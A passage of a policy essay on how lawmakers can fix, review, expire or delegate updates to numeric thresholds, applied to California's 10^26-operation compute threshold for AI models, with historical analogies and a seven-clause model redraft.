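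A threshold can change every year and still be predictable, as US merger law shows. In 2000 Congress set the minimum size of deal that companies must report at $50 million, and since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it every year in line with national income. By 2025 it was $126.4 million. Companies get a definite figure each year without anyone having to vote on it. An AI regulator could likewise publish an annual compute threshold based on the largest training run reported to it, with a floor to stop capable models from dropping out of coverage.

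### Review and expiry dates

A review clause, such as the one in SB 53, requires someone to re-examine a number by a certain date but leaves it in force. LawAI reports that American agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, although many experts recommend them and they often work well in other countries.

An expiry clause puts more pressure on people to reconsider a number, because the number lapses unless somebody renews it. But lawmakers can renew a number without rethinking it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 made some places get federal approval before changing their election rules. The requirement covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in November 1964. Congress set it to expire after five years, then renewed it in 1970 and 1975, adding data from the 1968 and 1972 elections, and again in 1982 and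 2006, without adding newer data. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing these places as out of date, which left the approval requirement unenforceable.

An expiry clause also does not remove a number from other rules that have adopted it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of new gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds, and the ban lapsed after ten years as planned. California and several other states have kept ten as their own limit.

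If lawmakers fail to agree, expiry can also remove a protection that most of them wanted. A drafter can reduce that danger by letting only the figure expire and writing a fallback figure into the law, so that the duties continue.

### Delegated power to update

Legislatures often let an agency change a number. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this matters more in federal law than in California law. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend its law when it needs to, but a federal amendment can take years even if most people agree on it.

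The longest American record of updating a computing threshold comes from export controls on supercomputers, which LawAI describes. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose about 436-fold in nine years, so officials evidently could change the value. But by the late 1990s anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no value of the limit would have worked. The government kept the measure until 2006. The episode supports the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as its value.

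Agencies can act faster than that. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just within the rules. A year later the department banned the redesigned chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait so the ban took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", though Nvidia had about a year to sell its redesigned chips before the ban.

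In its comments to California, LawAI lists three reasons for legislators to hesitate before granting such a power: companies can't plan if the threshold may change suddenly, an agency may extend the law to things nobody intended, and it may lack the expertise to choose well. LawAI's remedies include a fixed timetable, a list of the evidence the agency must consider, and a purpose clause that limits future changes. Such a clause might allow the agency to cover only "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and models that substantially increase a named risk. As another safeguard, the text of California's SB 1047 required a separate board to approve the agency's updates.

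The drafter also has to make sure that references to the number change when it does. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A contract that copies the whole phrase will use the current figure instead of the original.

California may soon try much faster updates. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI that builds its own successors, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. But Focal News' *California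 Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the office could set limits only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing too fast for developers to control.

With routine adjustments, companies could expect a new figure every three months, whereas under a conditional power they might face no limit at all until officials found a problem. Quarterly review is at the fast end of the three to six months that Casper and colleagues recommend. But a large training run can last longer than a quarter, so the law would have to specify which limit applies when the limit changes during a run. The first figures would also have influence beyond their first quarter, because officials would start each review from the previous quarter's number.

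### The case for a fixed number

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom LawAI cites, pointed out that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. With a fixed compute threshold, developers likewise know their duties in advance, and officials have a single total to check. Under a presumption, a relative threshold or a quarterly cap, developers and officials have more to work out, and a developer may have to pay lawyers to find out what its duties are.

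Critics of adjustable numbers also worry about lobbying. Every change to the supercomputer limit between 1991 and 2000 loosened it, as the affected companies wanted. The companies had a good argument, since foreign computers were improving and the old limits only cost American firms sales. Such changes are hard to judge from outside because a justified update and a successful lobbying campaign can produce the same number. If the law is hard to amend, companies at least have to win a public vote to change the number. But they can also get it changed while the bill is still a draft, as they did when California raised its revenue threshold to $500 million, and the change is then hard to reverse.

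How much flexibility a number needs depends on what it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes rules about process, such as registering a model, from rules about what a developer may do with it. If a registration threshold is wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. If a threshold for banning deployment is wrong, the mistake is expensive, so officials need careful analysis and a way to adapt the criteria. This division is sensible, but it considers only the models that a rule covers by mistake. A registration rule can also miss a dangerous model, and then the government may not find out that the model exists.

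### A redraft of the 10^26 line

SB 53 covers, in short, "models trained with more than 10^26 operations". Suppose that California had adopted the following in September 2025 instead, to take effect the next January:

1. Purpose: This Act is for the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. Training compute is a rough stand-in for that risk.
2. Threshold: A frontier model is one whose training, including fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, or more than the figure the Department of Technology has most recently published under clause 5.
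3. Derivation: The legislature took 10^26 from a federal order of October 2023, which gave no reason for it. It was then about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4.
4. Confidence: Low, with a pedigree of 3 out of 16. The right figure could be ten times lower or higher.
5. Early review: Large developers shall report the training compute of every model they release. If a model below the line performs as well as one above it, on tests the Department has named in advance, the Department shall finish a review within 90 days. It may then publish a new figure between 10^25 and 10^27, with 60 days' notice.
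6. Expiry: The figure of 10^26 lapses on 31 December 2027. If the Department has not published another by then, the line becomes 10^25.
7. Reuse: Anyone who adopts this figure should copy clauses 3, 4 and 6 with it. A law that copies it is not further evidence that it is right.

The two-year expiry date follows from clause 4. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another LawAI article, cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates a factor of three a year. At those rates, the capability available at a given amount of compute drifts by a factor of ten, the full margin the clause allows on either side, in 2.1 to 2.5 years, so the number expires shortly before the drift reaches that margin.

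The fallback in clause 6 is the lower end of the range, so that developers have a reason to want the review finished on time. That figure has no better basis than 10^26, and a delay by the Department would hurt smaller companies.

Clause 5 is there because the number may fail before it expires. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* calls for oversight systems that can "detect when their own instruments are losing fidelity", and a capable model below the threshold would be a sign of that loss. The Department has to name the tests beforehand, or people disputing the threshold will end up arguing over which test counts.

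With this text in force, the state would not have had to rely on a co-founder's remark to learn that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold. If one of them had matched a larger model in March, the Department could have put a lower threshold into force about 150 days later, in August. Under the actual law, a new threshold would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. Officials in other states would also have read, next to the number, that nobody had derived it from evidence of danger.

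The redraft would have made no difference to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the obstacle was the definition of an incident. It also depends on developers to report their compute honestly. It could not have stopped New York or Illinois from copying only clause 2. Those states could have referred to California's current figure instead of printing one, but courts in some states do not let a legislature adopt another state's future changes in advance, so their lawyers might well have advised printing 10^26.

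Clause 5 would have limited what lobbyists could win from the Department to a tenfold increase. They would have had a better chance in the legislature. The seven clauses take up about 200 words, and clause 5 gives an agency the kind of power that lawmakers took away from the Attorney General. Lawmakers would probably have removed this power too, leaving the Department unable to publish a new figure before the old one lapsed.
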